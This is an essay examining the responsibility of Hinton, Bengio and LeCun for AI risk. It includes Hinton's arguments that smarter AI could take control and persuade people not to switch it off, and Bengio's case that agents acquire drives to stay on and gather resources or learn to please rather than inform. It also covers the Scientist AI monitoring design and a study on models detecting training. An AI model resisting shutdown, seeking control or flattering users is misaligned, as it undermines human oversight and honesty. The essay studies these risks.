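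He did care about some uses of his work. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada, partly because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon. But in 2015 the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian reported in the *New Yorker* that Hinton had told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who had called the design of the hydrogen bomb technically sweet. Joseph Rotblat heard a similar reason from the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos.

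### What changed his mind

Early in 2023 Hinton came to believe that digital networks might learn better than brains do, because they had an advantage that no brain could have. Until then he had assumed that computer models were poor imitations of the brain and would improve as they became more like it.

The advantage lies in copying. Suppose that n computers run identical copies of a network, all with the same weights w. Each copy reads different text and works out its own correction to the weights, gᵢ. The copies then average their corrections, and all make the same change:

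w ← w − η · (1/n)(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

When a thousand copies of a model divide up the text, each reads a thousandth of it but benefits from all of it. This works only because the copies are identical, so each weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same wiring, so a person cannot pass on connection strengths directly. She has to put what she knows into words, and her listener has to work out what to change. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information, while an update to a model with a trillion weights carries trillions.

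Hinton also pointed out that systems such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could learn new things very quickly once trained. He called the result "a new and better form of intelligence" (Fortune, 2023). In a television interview that October, he suggested that the connections in such a model probably held much more knowledge than a human has (Fortune, 2023).

Hinton's comparison of brains and computers is a good reason to expect rapid progress, but it does not show that a capable system would try to take control. He argues for that separately. One argument is that more intelligent things are rarely controlled by less intelligent ones. The only good exception he knows is a baby controlling its mother, which took a great deal of evolution to produce. Another is that people might be unable to switch such a system off, because it would have learned from every novel and from Machiavelli how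 to talk them out of it. The comparison mainly changed his view of how soon these arguments would matter. Even then he was not certain of them, and he said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that nobody really knew what was going to happen and that he was "just sounding the alarm".

### Leaving Google

The *New York Times* announced Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May 2023. Ten minutes later he met an interviewer from The Spectator and told her he had been unable to sleep for months (*Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*). According to the headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), he regrets his life's work because it can be hard to stop bad actors from misusing it. So the regret he voiced that day concerned both what people might do with AI and what AI might do by itself.

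Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, lists Hinton's age and his change of mind about digital intelligence among his reasons for leaving Google. Hinton also wanted to speak freely, which some readers took to mean that he had left to criticise the company. He corrected them on Twitter, writing that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

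Hinton's resignation was less of a protest than Rotblat's, but it removed a conflict of interest. This matters because he wants to warn the public about AI, and an audience can reasonably wonder what a vice-president of Google is leaving out.

### The prize and the campaign

The Nobel Prize in October 2024 gave Hinton a much larger audience. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) calls him both a pioneer of AI and the "front man of alarm" in its headline. In a telephone call within hours of the news (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*), he hoped the prize would make him more credible when he said that language models really do understand what they are saying. He wanted governments to force the big companies to spend far more of their resources on safety research. Asked about Asilomar, he called the biologists' agreement impressive and a good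 model, but he expected AI to be much harder to control because it has many more practical applications than cloning.

He admitted in that call that he had no simple solution. Everyone knows that the answer to climate change is to stop burning carbon, he said, but nobody yet knew how to keep control of AI. Two months later he gave a 50% chance that AI would be smarter than people within roughly four to nineteen years. He said that anyone who was sure either that all would be well or that the machines would take over was crazy.

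*Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025) describes Hinton's campaign as aimed at governments, corporations and citizens. That December he was proposing that designers give AI something like a mother's instincts, an idea he developed from the example of the baby. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. That month he also answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In mid-November, while European leaders were debating regulation, he warned that humanity could be "toast" if it failed to control AI, according to *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'* (Burne, 2026).

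Hinton's advice had become more definite by then. He wanted companies to slow down and to prove to an independent authority that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. On 20 November, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported his view that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting nearly enough effort into finding out how.

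### The normal excuse

When the *New York Times* asked Hinton in 2023 about his part in developing AI, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. Calling this replaceability argument an excuse is candid, because an excuse concedes that something may have gone wrong and denies only that the speaker is to blame. In December 2025, asked whether his work might have helped push humanity into a dangerous future, he said that without him things might have been delayed "a week or two", adding, "so I don't feel that guilty" (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*).

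It is hard to believe that Hinton's absence would have delayed the field by only a week or two. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he explained his nickname, the godfather of AI, by saying that not many people believed neural networks could work. In the Nobel interview he said that the AI establishment more or less refused to let people publish on them. If so few people were doing the work, and against such hostility, losing one of the most determined should have delayed it longer.

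The best evidence for Hinton's excuse comes from his critic Jürgen Schmidhuber. If Schmidhuber's history of the field is right, others were close behind Hinton, and his absence might have delayed the field by a year or a few years but would not have prevented modern AI. That delay is long enough to matter to someone who thinks safety research needs more time. Hinton can therefore fairly say that he did not determine whether the technology would exist, which is a weaker excuse than the one he gives.

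A further difficulty is that Hinton doubts the same argument when companies use it. Anthropic justifies building powerful models partly on the grounds that China may otherwise get there first. Hinton told Kennedy that it was good that the company at least warned of the dangers, but he was not convinced by this rationale. He asked whether someone worried about safety should join such a company in the hope that it would win, or just try to slow everything down, and he favours slowing down.

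Hinton can hold both positions without contradiction because his excuse concerns work he has already done, while the company's argument concerns work it intends to do. Someone can regret an act that made little difference and still refuse to repeat it. But this distinction defends him less well for the years before 2023, because when he declined to give Bostrom the "usual arguments" in 2015, whatever they were, he was explaining why he meant to carry on.

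### Two kinds of regret

On the day the Nobel committee announced his prize, a reporter asked Hinton whether he had regrets. He distinguished the guilt of having done something you knew you shouldn't do from the regret of someone who would do the same again in the same circumstances but fears it may turn out badly. He said he had the second kind, because he worried that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control.

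The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar feeling in the 1970s, which he called agent-regret. His example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and people would think less of him if he didn't. He will also want to make up for it, although he is not to blame. Hinton's regret differs because the worst harm he fears has not happened, and he still has a chance to help prevent it.

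However, his division leaves out negligence. "The same circumstances" include the same ignorance, so saying he would do the same again doesn't settle whether he should have known more. Hinton himself addressed that question two months later, when he was asked what he could have done differently in his career and said he wished he had been concerned about the existential threat sooner. He noted that Alan Turing had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than they were. The idea was therefore available throughout Hinton's career, but he explained that most people don't consider the problem until it gets close.

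Hinton had given some thought to the consequences of his work. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI* describes a German documentary in which he recalls believing that he had developed great things, which would improve health care and education and make everyone richer. He now thinks it doesn't work like that. If he was negligent, it was in imagining the benefits in some detail while putting off thinking about the dangers.

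Hinton's remark that drew the most attention came in an interview with the *Guardian* in early November 2026. Tom's Guide quotes him as saying "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it", but its headline, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, omits "it might be that". Hinton also told the *Guardian* that he was not a doomer and that AI could still lead to a wonderful future.

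Hinton says "we" in this remark because he is judging whether humanity gained from a technology that thousands of people built. By his own account, he could not have prevented it by staying out. The remark is therefore compatible with his lack of guilt, though newspapers could easily present it as a confession. It also bears on what people should do collectively from now on, since governments together can slow a technology that no single researcher could have stopped. Hinton drew that conclusion himself on CNN, where he called it foolish to keep developing such systems before people understand how to live with them.

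### A duty that comes from being heard

Hinton's clearest statement about his own responsibility is in *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, a feature documentary by Nick Holt that premiered at the Tribeca festival in New York on 6 June 2026. Weitzman (2026), reviewing the premiere, quotes Hinton as saying that his "main mission now is to warn people".

In the film, Hinton says he feels he has a duty because his reputation makes him a spokesman. He adds, as Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* translates it, that he must use this reputation to the full for the cause. In the stronger translations in iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* and Standart's *Баща на изкуствения интелект видя апокалипсис. Нов Чернобил*, he must stake all of it.

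Hinton reasons that he ought to give a warning because people listen to him and it might reduce a serious danger. This reasoning rests on his present influence rather than on what he did in 1986 or 2012, so it gives him a forward-looking responsibility and leaves the question of blame open. Holt, the film's director, explains Hinton's importance by what he caused. In his account of making the film (Creamer, 2026, in *BTS*), Holt says that no one on the planet was more responsible for the development of AI, and he reports that Hinton regarded raising awareness as a public duty.

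It follows that the duty would also apply to an equally famous person who had built nothing. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, had made no contribution to neural networks, but when he told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race, newspapers around the world printed what he said. On Hinton's reasoning, Hawking was right to speak and might have been wrong to keep quiet. Seppo Linnainmaa, whom few people outside the field have heard of, would have little or no duty of this kind.

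Fame alone can't be enough, though, because a famous footballer could only repeat what others had told him about AI. Hinton seems to assume that a spokesman must understand the subject. When the Nobel interviewer asked what responsibilities scientists have in society, Hinton replied that scientists understand this technology much better than politicians or the public do, and added that they still disagree. He did not name a duty, but his answer and the statement in the film together suggest the plausible rule that people who both understand a danger and can get a hearing should warn others about it. Hawking met the second condition better than the first, and most AI researchers meet only the first.

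A duty based on influence can also end. If enough other people gave the same warning just as effectively, Hinton could retire with a clear conscience, much as a doctor helping a passenger on an aeroplane may sit down when a better-qualified one arrives. A duty based on having caused the danger would be harder to give up, and many people would probably feel that Hinton, unlike Hawking, was abandoning a problem he helped create. That feeling is some evidence that his part in creating the danger adds to the duty he already has, but he can know what to do next without deciding how much it adds.

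### Too late, and too cheap

Google bought the three-person company Hinton had formed with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, for $44 million according to the journalist Cade Metz. Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023, while neural networks advanced from winning contests to being widely used in products. Critics can say that he warned the public only after he had done the work and been paid for it.

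Hinton answers that he didn't believe in the danger until early 2023, and that he left Google within months of changing his mind. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* cites his comment in 2025 that ten years earlier he had not believed AI would get this far. There is no good reason to think he is lying. He told Bostrom, in front of a reporter, that governments would abuse the technology, and he probably would not have done so if he had been hiding his fears to protect his salary.

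Hinton's sincerity is a full defense against the charge of concealment, but only a partial one against the charge of delay. Even if superintelligence had been 30 or 50 years away, working out how to control it might have taken that long. Hinton now urges a great deal of basic research on this problem while saying that nobody knows when the machines will arrive. He could have reasoned the same way in 2015. He could reply that there was little to study before large language models existed, which is partly true, but he has generally said instead that he wishes he had thought about it sooner, which is the better answer and makes it more urgent that he speak now.

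The other objection is that regret without guilt involves very little sacrifice. Rotblat was 36 when he left the bomb project, and he later changed fields. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, partly because of his age, and he kept his honours. He told the New Statesman in 2023 that he believed his own warnings intellectually but not emotionally, because the prospect was too awful. A sceptic might conclude that his position is comfortable because it lets him deplore the results of his work without believing he did anything wrong.

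Hinton gave away his share of the Nobel money. Half went to a Canadian organisation that trains people in indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. He offered the other half to Terrence Sejnowski, his partner on the Boltzmann machine, because they had agreed in the 1980s to split any Nobel Prize. Sejnowski refused it, so Hinton used it to set up a prize in his name for young researchers with unorthodox theories of the brain. Neither gift was meant to repair harm from AI, and Hinton did not present them that way.

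Hinton has staked his reputation on predictions that people can check, although a Nobel laureate in his late seventies could protect it by saying nothing more. He told the *Guardian* that in 2026 or 2027 the world would see an AI accident comparable to Chernobyl, such as widespread power cuts or a week-long collapse of the financial system, and that it might finally make people pay attention. If no such accident happens by the end of 2027, critics could cite that forecast alongside his earlier, mistaken one about the end of radiologists.

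## Yoshua Bengio: a founder who now directs research on AI risk

Yoshua Bengio has used his reputation to take on two new jobs, while Hinton uses his mainly to warn people. Since November 2023 Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the scientific evidence and has the support of about thirty governments. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build a safer kind of AI. These positions give him some control over which dangers officials read about and which remedies get money. Hinton recognises a duty to warn, but such a duty doesn't obviously give a researcher the right to that control.

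### From social good to catastrophe

Bengio began his research career in 1986 and spent most of it looking for the principles behind intelligence. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that for most of those years he ignored that people can use the same discovery for good or harm, because his results seemed far from human abilities. He now calls this wrong and short-sighted.

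Bengio cared about the social effects of AI once companies began to use it widely. He worked on drug discovery, climate change and the biases that lead software to discriminate. He contributed to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017–2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for an intergovernmental partnership. He favoured a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he writes that he had also discussed the concentration of expertise, power and capital in a few hands. The dangers he had in mind came from what people might do with AI, and he expected that a few adjustments, such as rules against discrimination, would keep the field on a good course.

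Bengio also knew the argument that AI might escape human control. Before publication he read *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains how a machine's behaviour could differ from what its makers intended. Bengio understood the reasoning but did not apply it to his own career. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had known of such arguments for more than a decade, partly through his student David Krueger. Wiblin recalled a 2019 newspaper interview in which Bengio had apparently called the worry "ridiculous". Bengio thought he had meant the plot of the *Terminator* films, but he admitted that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future.

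His reasons at the time were common among AI researchers. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before then. He also thought human-level AI would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. Although this last point is a fair reason to postpone some safety research, it is a weak justification for continuing capabilities research, the work that makes AI able to do more, because that work was bringing the unknown systems closer.

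When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he suspected that OpenAI had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had spent years trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, and had argued in his papers that they lacked essential ingredients. He now estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. Hinton's argument that identical copies of an AI can pool what they learn persuaded him that superhuman AI would follow.

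Bengio concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that researchers, including him, were racing to build one anyway. In a TIME interview that August, he compared this realization to believing you had acted well all your life, then hearing you had been building a bomb.

### The pull of a life's work

On 31 May 2023 a BBC headline reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never used the word. He had told the BBC that the change was emotionally hard for people who had built their careers and identities on the idea of bringing something good to the world. He wrote the August essay partly to explain what he meant.

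The explanation is that people want to think of themselves as good, and this makes them productive. A researcher who accepts that her work might do great harm has to question her own worth as well as her conclusions, so she finds reassuring arguments more convincing than she should. Bengio told Wiblin that he was motivated by the wish to feel good about his work, and that money had nothing to do with it. Reason alone did not overcome this wish; he also needed an opposing emotion, his love for his children and for a grandson who was 20 months old when he wrote the essay.

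This is franker than Hinton's explanation that most people ignore the problem until it gets close. Bengio had a book on the problem and a student who took it seriously, but he ignored it. Most of his peers did too, which partly excuses him if the standard is what a reasonable researcher would have foreseen, but Russell and Krueger, who were also his peers, took the problem seriously.

These psychological explanations can't settle who is right about the danger. Wiblin objected that critics can just as easily attribute fear of AI to science fiction, or to the wish to believe that one's safety work matters. Bengio is open to the same suspicion, because his career and identity now depend on the danger being real. He agreed with Wiblin that someone has to answer the arguments one by one. He said he had hoped for a while that a colleague would reassure him, and had talked to people who thought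 all would be well, but their arguments did not persuade him.

Bengio also argues in the essay that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, while people who make decisions should act before they are sure. His example is a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi, who put the chance at 10%, thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. This distinction helps to explain Bengio's two later jobs, since he has to avoid unsupported claims as chair of the international report but can take precautions against uncertain risks at LawZero.

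### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. He explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the report was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists summarise climate research for governments.

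The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. Each country at the summit nominates an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decision on scope, writers and wording. The writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Panel members who still object to a near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

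Bengio therefore has more freedom than his counterparts at the IPCC, where government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. No minister can delete a finding from his report. But the report also depends more on his judgement about what matters. He has chosen the subject and the writers, and a footnote is a weak check on that influence.

An interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), appeared in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. It described experts' conflicting views of what AI could already do and how likely extreme harms were, as Computer Weekly noted in *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and involved 100 experts. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group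 of mostly rich countries, nominated members of its panel. The secretariat sits in Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as an arrangement until the report finds a permanent international home.

More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, including a writing team of over 30. Twenty-nine countries and the same three organisations nominated its panel, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies read a combined draft. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so the largest developers could comment on an assessment of their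 own products, though the writers decided which comments to accept. The senior advisers included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts the more dramatic forecasts. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers.

The report is not allowed to recommend policy. Instead, it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. It is difficult to describe remedies at length without seeming to favour some of them. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says that the 2026 edition recommends layering several methods of managing risk. A minister could easily mistake this advice on technique for advice on what the law should require.

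### LawZero's reasoning

At LawZero, Bengio can openly promote a remedy that he, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), four months before the organisation launched. They argue that the danger comes from combining high intelligence with agency, the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since it can do little to achieve the goal if someone stops it. Designers cannot state goals precisely enough to rule out every harmful way of achieving them. Even when they specify a goal well, the system may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour during testing.

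Current training methods can give an AI such goals by accident. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, including writing by people who scheme and fear death. Its developers then reward the answers that human judges like, which may teach it to please people when it should inform them. Bengio and colleagues want to separate understanding from agency by building a "Scientist AI" that would estimate what is true without preferring any outcome. It could help human scientists with research, check actions proposed by other companies' agents, and eventually help people build more intelligent systems safely.

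Bengio and his co-authors appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid risking catastrophe when its probability is unknown. That is a good reason to look for alternatives to AI agents, but whether Scientist AI is a good one depends on how it works.

### An honest predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design. Software first converts the training data into statements that are either true or false. If a website claims that a herb cures headaches, the predictor gets the statement "this website claimed that the herb cures headaches", which is certainly true, and has to estimate separately whether the herb works. Only direct measurements, computer calculations and proofs count as facts from the start.

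The predictor then learns to estimate the probability of a statement y in a context x. The ideal answer starts from a prior, P₀, which gives every hypothesis a probability before any evidence, and takes account of the n items in the data set Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Say the prior gives the herb an even chance of working. Websites that sell it would probably praise it either way, so let the probability of all that praise be 0.9 if it works and 0.8 if it doesn't. Bayes's rule then gives

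(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53

The advertising has hardly changed the estimate, whereas a model that learned only to continue such text would repeat the praise. For harder questions, another component proposes explanations and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. People can inspect the resulting chain of reasoning.

Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It asks the predictor for the probability of a particular harm if the answer goes out, p₁, and if it does not, p₀. It withholds the answer when

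log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α

where the designers choose the limit α. If an answer would raise the chance of a disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 100, for example, the odds go up about a hundredfold and the left side is about 4.6. A system with α set at 2 would withhold it.

The main safety rule is that, during training, developers must never favour one version of the predictor because of what its answers would bring about in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. An economic forecaster who gains from being right might start a panic to make his prediction come true, and the rule is meant to give the predictor no such incentive. It would forbid developers to test several versions on customers and keep whichever led to the best results. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers could include later events in the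 data for a new training run, but only as further observations to explain.

From this they derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group all possible predictors by their error on the training task. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

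Bengio and colleagues argue that only a tiny share of predictors are dangerous, because serious harm would require many false assurances of safety, consistent with one another, across many questions. They also argue that training could raise this share only by a small factor, because nothing in training rewards that pattern. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

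### Doubts about the design

Bengio and colleagues give reasons for expecting C and R to be small, but they have not measured either for a working system. They specify what the software that separates claims from facts must do, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. They also define safety relative to Pₙ, the best estimate from the available data, so an honest predictor could approve a hazardous action if the data contain no evidence of the hazard. They have not fully solved the problem of extracting information that a system has learned but does not put into words.

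They limit their argument to the risk that a predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero acknowledged most of these limits in its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), but also called the system "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI.

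Other researchers doubt that anyone can separate predictors from agents so neatly. In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on LessWrong, an online forum, a critic imagined a program that only rates chess moves. Anyone who always plays its highest-rated move has a chess-playing agent, without changing the program. The critic also expected most of the proposed safeguards to fail once a system became much more capable than people. A defender replied that how a system is trained matters more than what its output is called. A system that developers select for its long-term results in the world is likely to become a powerful agent, while one they select for accuracy is much less likely to. The critic accepted that this was a matter of degree and called the research direction promising. Another commenter pointed out that if agency helps a system do useful work, a less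 agentic design may need more computing power to do the same work, and the extra power might bring back some of the agency.

Bengio has since moved towards the critic's position on chess. He told Wiblin in April 2026 that he had put too much emphasis on avoiding agents, because the world wants agents and is building them. His next step is to ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal safely, and to use the answers to choose actions. This would work like the chess program, with the predictor doing the rating. He believes that similar mathematics can guarantee the safety of such an agent, but the proof published in July 2026 does not cover agents. LawZero's safety case is therefore strongest for a predictor that doesn't act as an agent, which fewer customers want.

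Time and money are further obstacles. Bengio told Wiblin that a full-scale version would cost billions of dollars, though it could reuse most current techniques and data. Wiblin asked why companies were not already investing in the method if it would also make AI more capable. Bengio answered that competition kept them busy with small improvements to what they already had, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, but the competition still keeps companies focused on small improvements.

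There is little experimental evidence so far. In late November 2026 LawZero listed one experimental study among its research. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with between 8 and 32 billion weights while the models processed a sentence, then asked the models during which sentence this had happened. The models could easily tell, often without error. LawZero's researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training. That would be a reason to worry about current systems, but the study did not test Scientist AI.

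### Should leading researchers shape the work on risk?

Bengio's career since 2023 suggests a general argument, which runs as follows:

1. Leading researchers understand AI systems better than almost anyone else.
2. They can attract talented people and money to work on the risks.
3. Governments listen to them.
4. They helped create the danger, so they owe some repair.
5. People with these abilities and this debt should shape later work on the risks.

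Therefore leading researchers should shape that work.

The claim about understanding is true of how networks learn, and LawZero's design draws on that knowledge. But someone skilled at building a system may not be good at judging its effects on the world. Bengio was among the people who knew the most about AI when he estimated that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and ChatGPT surprised him. He concedes in the August essay that researchers cannot settle questions about catastrophe with controlled experiments and must reason more like social scientists. He also says in the FAQ that he is not an ethics expert.

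The best reply is that nobody has a long record of judging such risks, so society should pool several kinds of knowledge. The international report does this by including economists, lawyers and specialists in biological weapons. Bengio's expertise qualifies him for that group, but it gives him no special insight into labour markets or the behaviour of states. He told Wiblin that a few people using AI to seize power is now probably a more likely catastrophe than losing control of AI, and his expertise gives him no special insight into that comparison either. He ranks the risks in that order partly because he thinks he has found a way to prevent loss of control, so the ranking depends on a system he has yet to build.

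Bengio can raise money on a scale that few people who study AI risk could match. LawZero had about $35 million from philanthropists in April 2026. On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. The money also complicates LawZero's position. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, but two governments may now become by far its largest funders.

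Raising money for a research approach doesn't show that the money will be spent well. Bengio argues that even a 1% chance of disaster is unacceptable, so people should try every promising approach. But this argument applies equally to every other promising approach, so it can't show how much funding his own deserves.

Governments listen to him, since one put him in charge of the report and two are financing his laboratory, but their reasons aren't always the ones he would choose. In the September announcement, the Canadian ministers spoke of sovereignty, jobs and domestic industry as well as safety. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that Scientist AI "works purely on the basis of facts", though it does not exist yet. A famous scientist can get officials to back an idea they can't check. Independent review therefore matters more when the scientist is eminent, though his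 eminence may make reviewers reluctant to reject the idea.

The premise of repair applies most clearly to founders. Other experts may understand AI and have influence with ministers, but they did not spend decades making it more capable. Bengio's admission that he was short-sighted strengthens the case that he has a duty to help, even if he is only slightly to blame. But that duty does not give him a right to be in charge. A company that pollutes a river should pay for the clean-up, but the people downstream would rightly object if it also decided which stretches to clean. On this premise, Bengio should give his time and knowledge to reducing the risks, and he could fully meet that duty by working under somebody else.

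The step from having these qualities to shaping the whole field is therefore the weakest part of the argument. One worry is that a founder will narrow the agenda to his own interests. The international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage in 2025 but dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. According to Futurism, the journalist Alex Reisner complained that Bengio spoke about future deception and political manipulation by AI without mentioning the fake videos already affecting public debate, and said little about chatbots' effects on mental health. In the same article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warns that researchers are worrying about the wrong things in AI.

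Bengio and his colleagues reply that they narrowed the report after wide consultation, and that a new United Nations panel covers the broader subjects. The 2026 edition also keeps chapters on fraud, fake intimate images, employment and human autonomy. The change is reasonable if the United Nations panel does its job, but it shows how much depends on a few people's choice of scope, which the rules for the first report left to the chair. The criticism applies more strongly to LawZero, which has committed its money to one approach that Bengio conceived. The defence is that the large companies are all pursuing variations of another approach, so a well-funded rival makes safety research more varied.

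Founders may also protect the field that made them famous. Scientist AI would keep most of today's methods, and one of its purposes is to help build superintelligence, so a sceptic could say that Bengio's response to the dangers of AI is more AI research. But he has also supported restrictions that most of the industry opposed, including California's SB 1047. He asks companies not to let AI systems they cannot trust design the next generation. He also wants a treaty in which countries promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others. In seeking government involvement, he differs from at least one organiser of the Asilomar conference, who hoped to keep governments out of biology.

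He has a more specific conflict of interest because he chairs a report that assesses technical safeguards while he raises money for one of them. The 2026 edition prints his LawZero affiliation beside his name, so readers can allow for it, but they can't tell how a chair without a safeguard of his own would have treated the alternatives. Governments could remove the conflict by appointing another chair, but they would lose Bengio's reputation, which persuaded many people to read the report.

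Those who worked on the danger while Bengio was paying it no attention have the most reason to resent this arrangement. Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had all made the central arguments before 2020. Others had studied "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, years before LawZero described Scientist AI as a novel approach. Bengio and colleagues cite this work, Russell is a senior adviser to the report, and LawZero's particular combination of ideas may well be new. But Bengio got the commission and the money, although the others had a better record of foreseeing the problem.

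His supporters can reply that his change of mind also helped those researchers, because ministers who had ignored them for years began to take the subject seriously when a Turing Award winner raised it. That is probably true, and it is a good reason for Bengio to introduce them to ministers. Canada and Germany could set aside part of any future funding for researchers who have a good record of anticipating the risks but are not famous enough to raise money easily.

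## Yann LeCun's dissent: how much the founders' authority is worth as evidence

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and understands neural networks as well as they do. But in October 2026 he said that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Anyone who believes Hinton's warning because Hinton helped build the technology has as much reason to believe LeCun, who thinks the warning is wrong.

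### Why he expects language models to fall short

In September 2026, LeCun said at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, that large language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). But he expects them to become even more useful for writing code, according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

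One of his reasons is the amount of data. In an interview that the Chinese site DoNews reported in November 2026, he estimated that developers train a typical large model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three bytes each, that comes to something under 100 terabytes, and it is almost all the text on the public internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes to the brain every second:

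16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun argues that a small child has already seen as much data as there is in the text the largest models are trained on. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much someone can learn. What a child sees changes little from one second to the next, while text is a condensed record of what people have already worked out. Children born blind receive almost no visual data and still grow up as intelligent as anyone else. The calculation also applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers now also train models on images and reward them for completing tasks.

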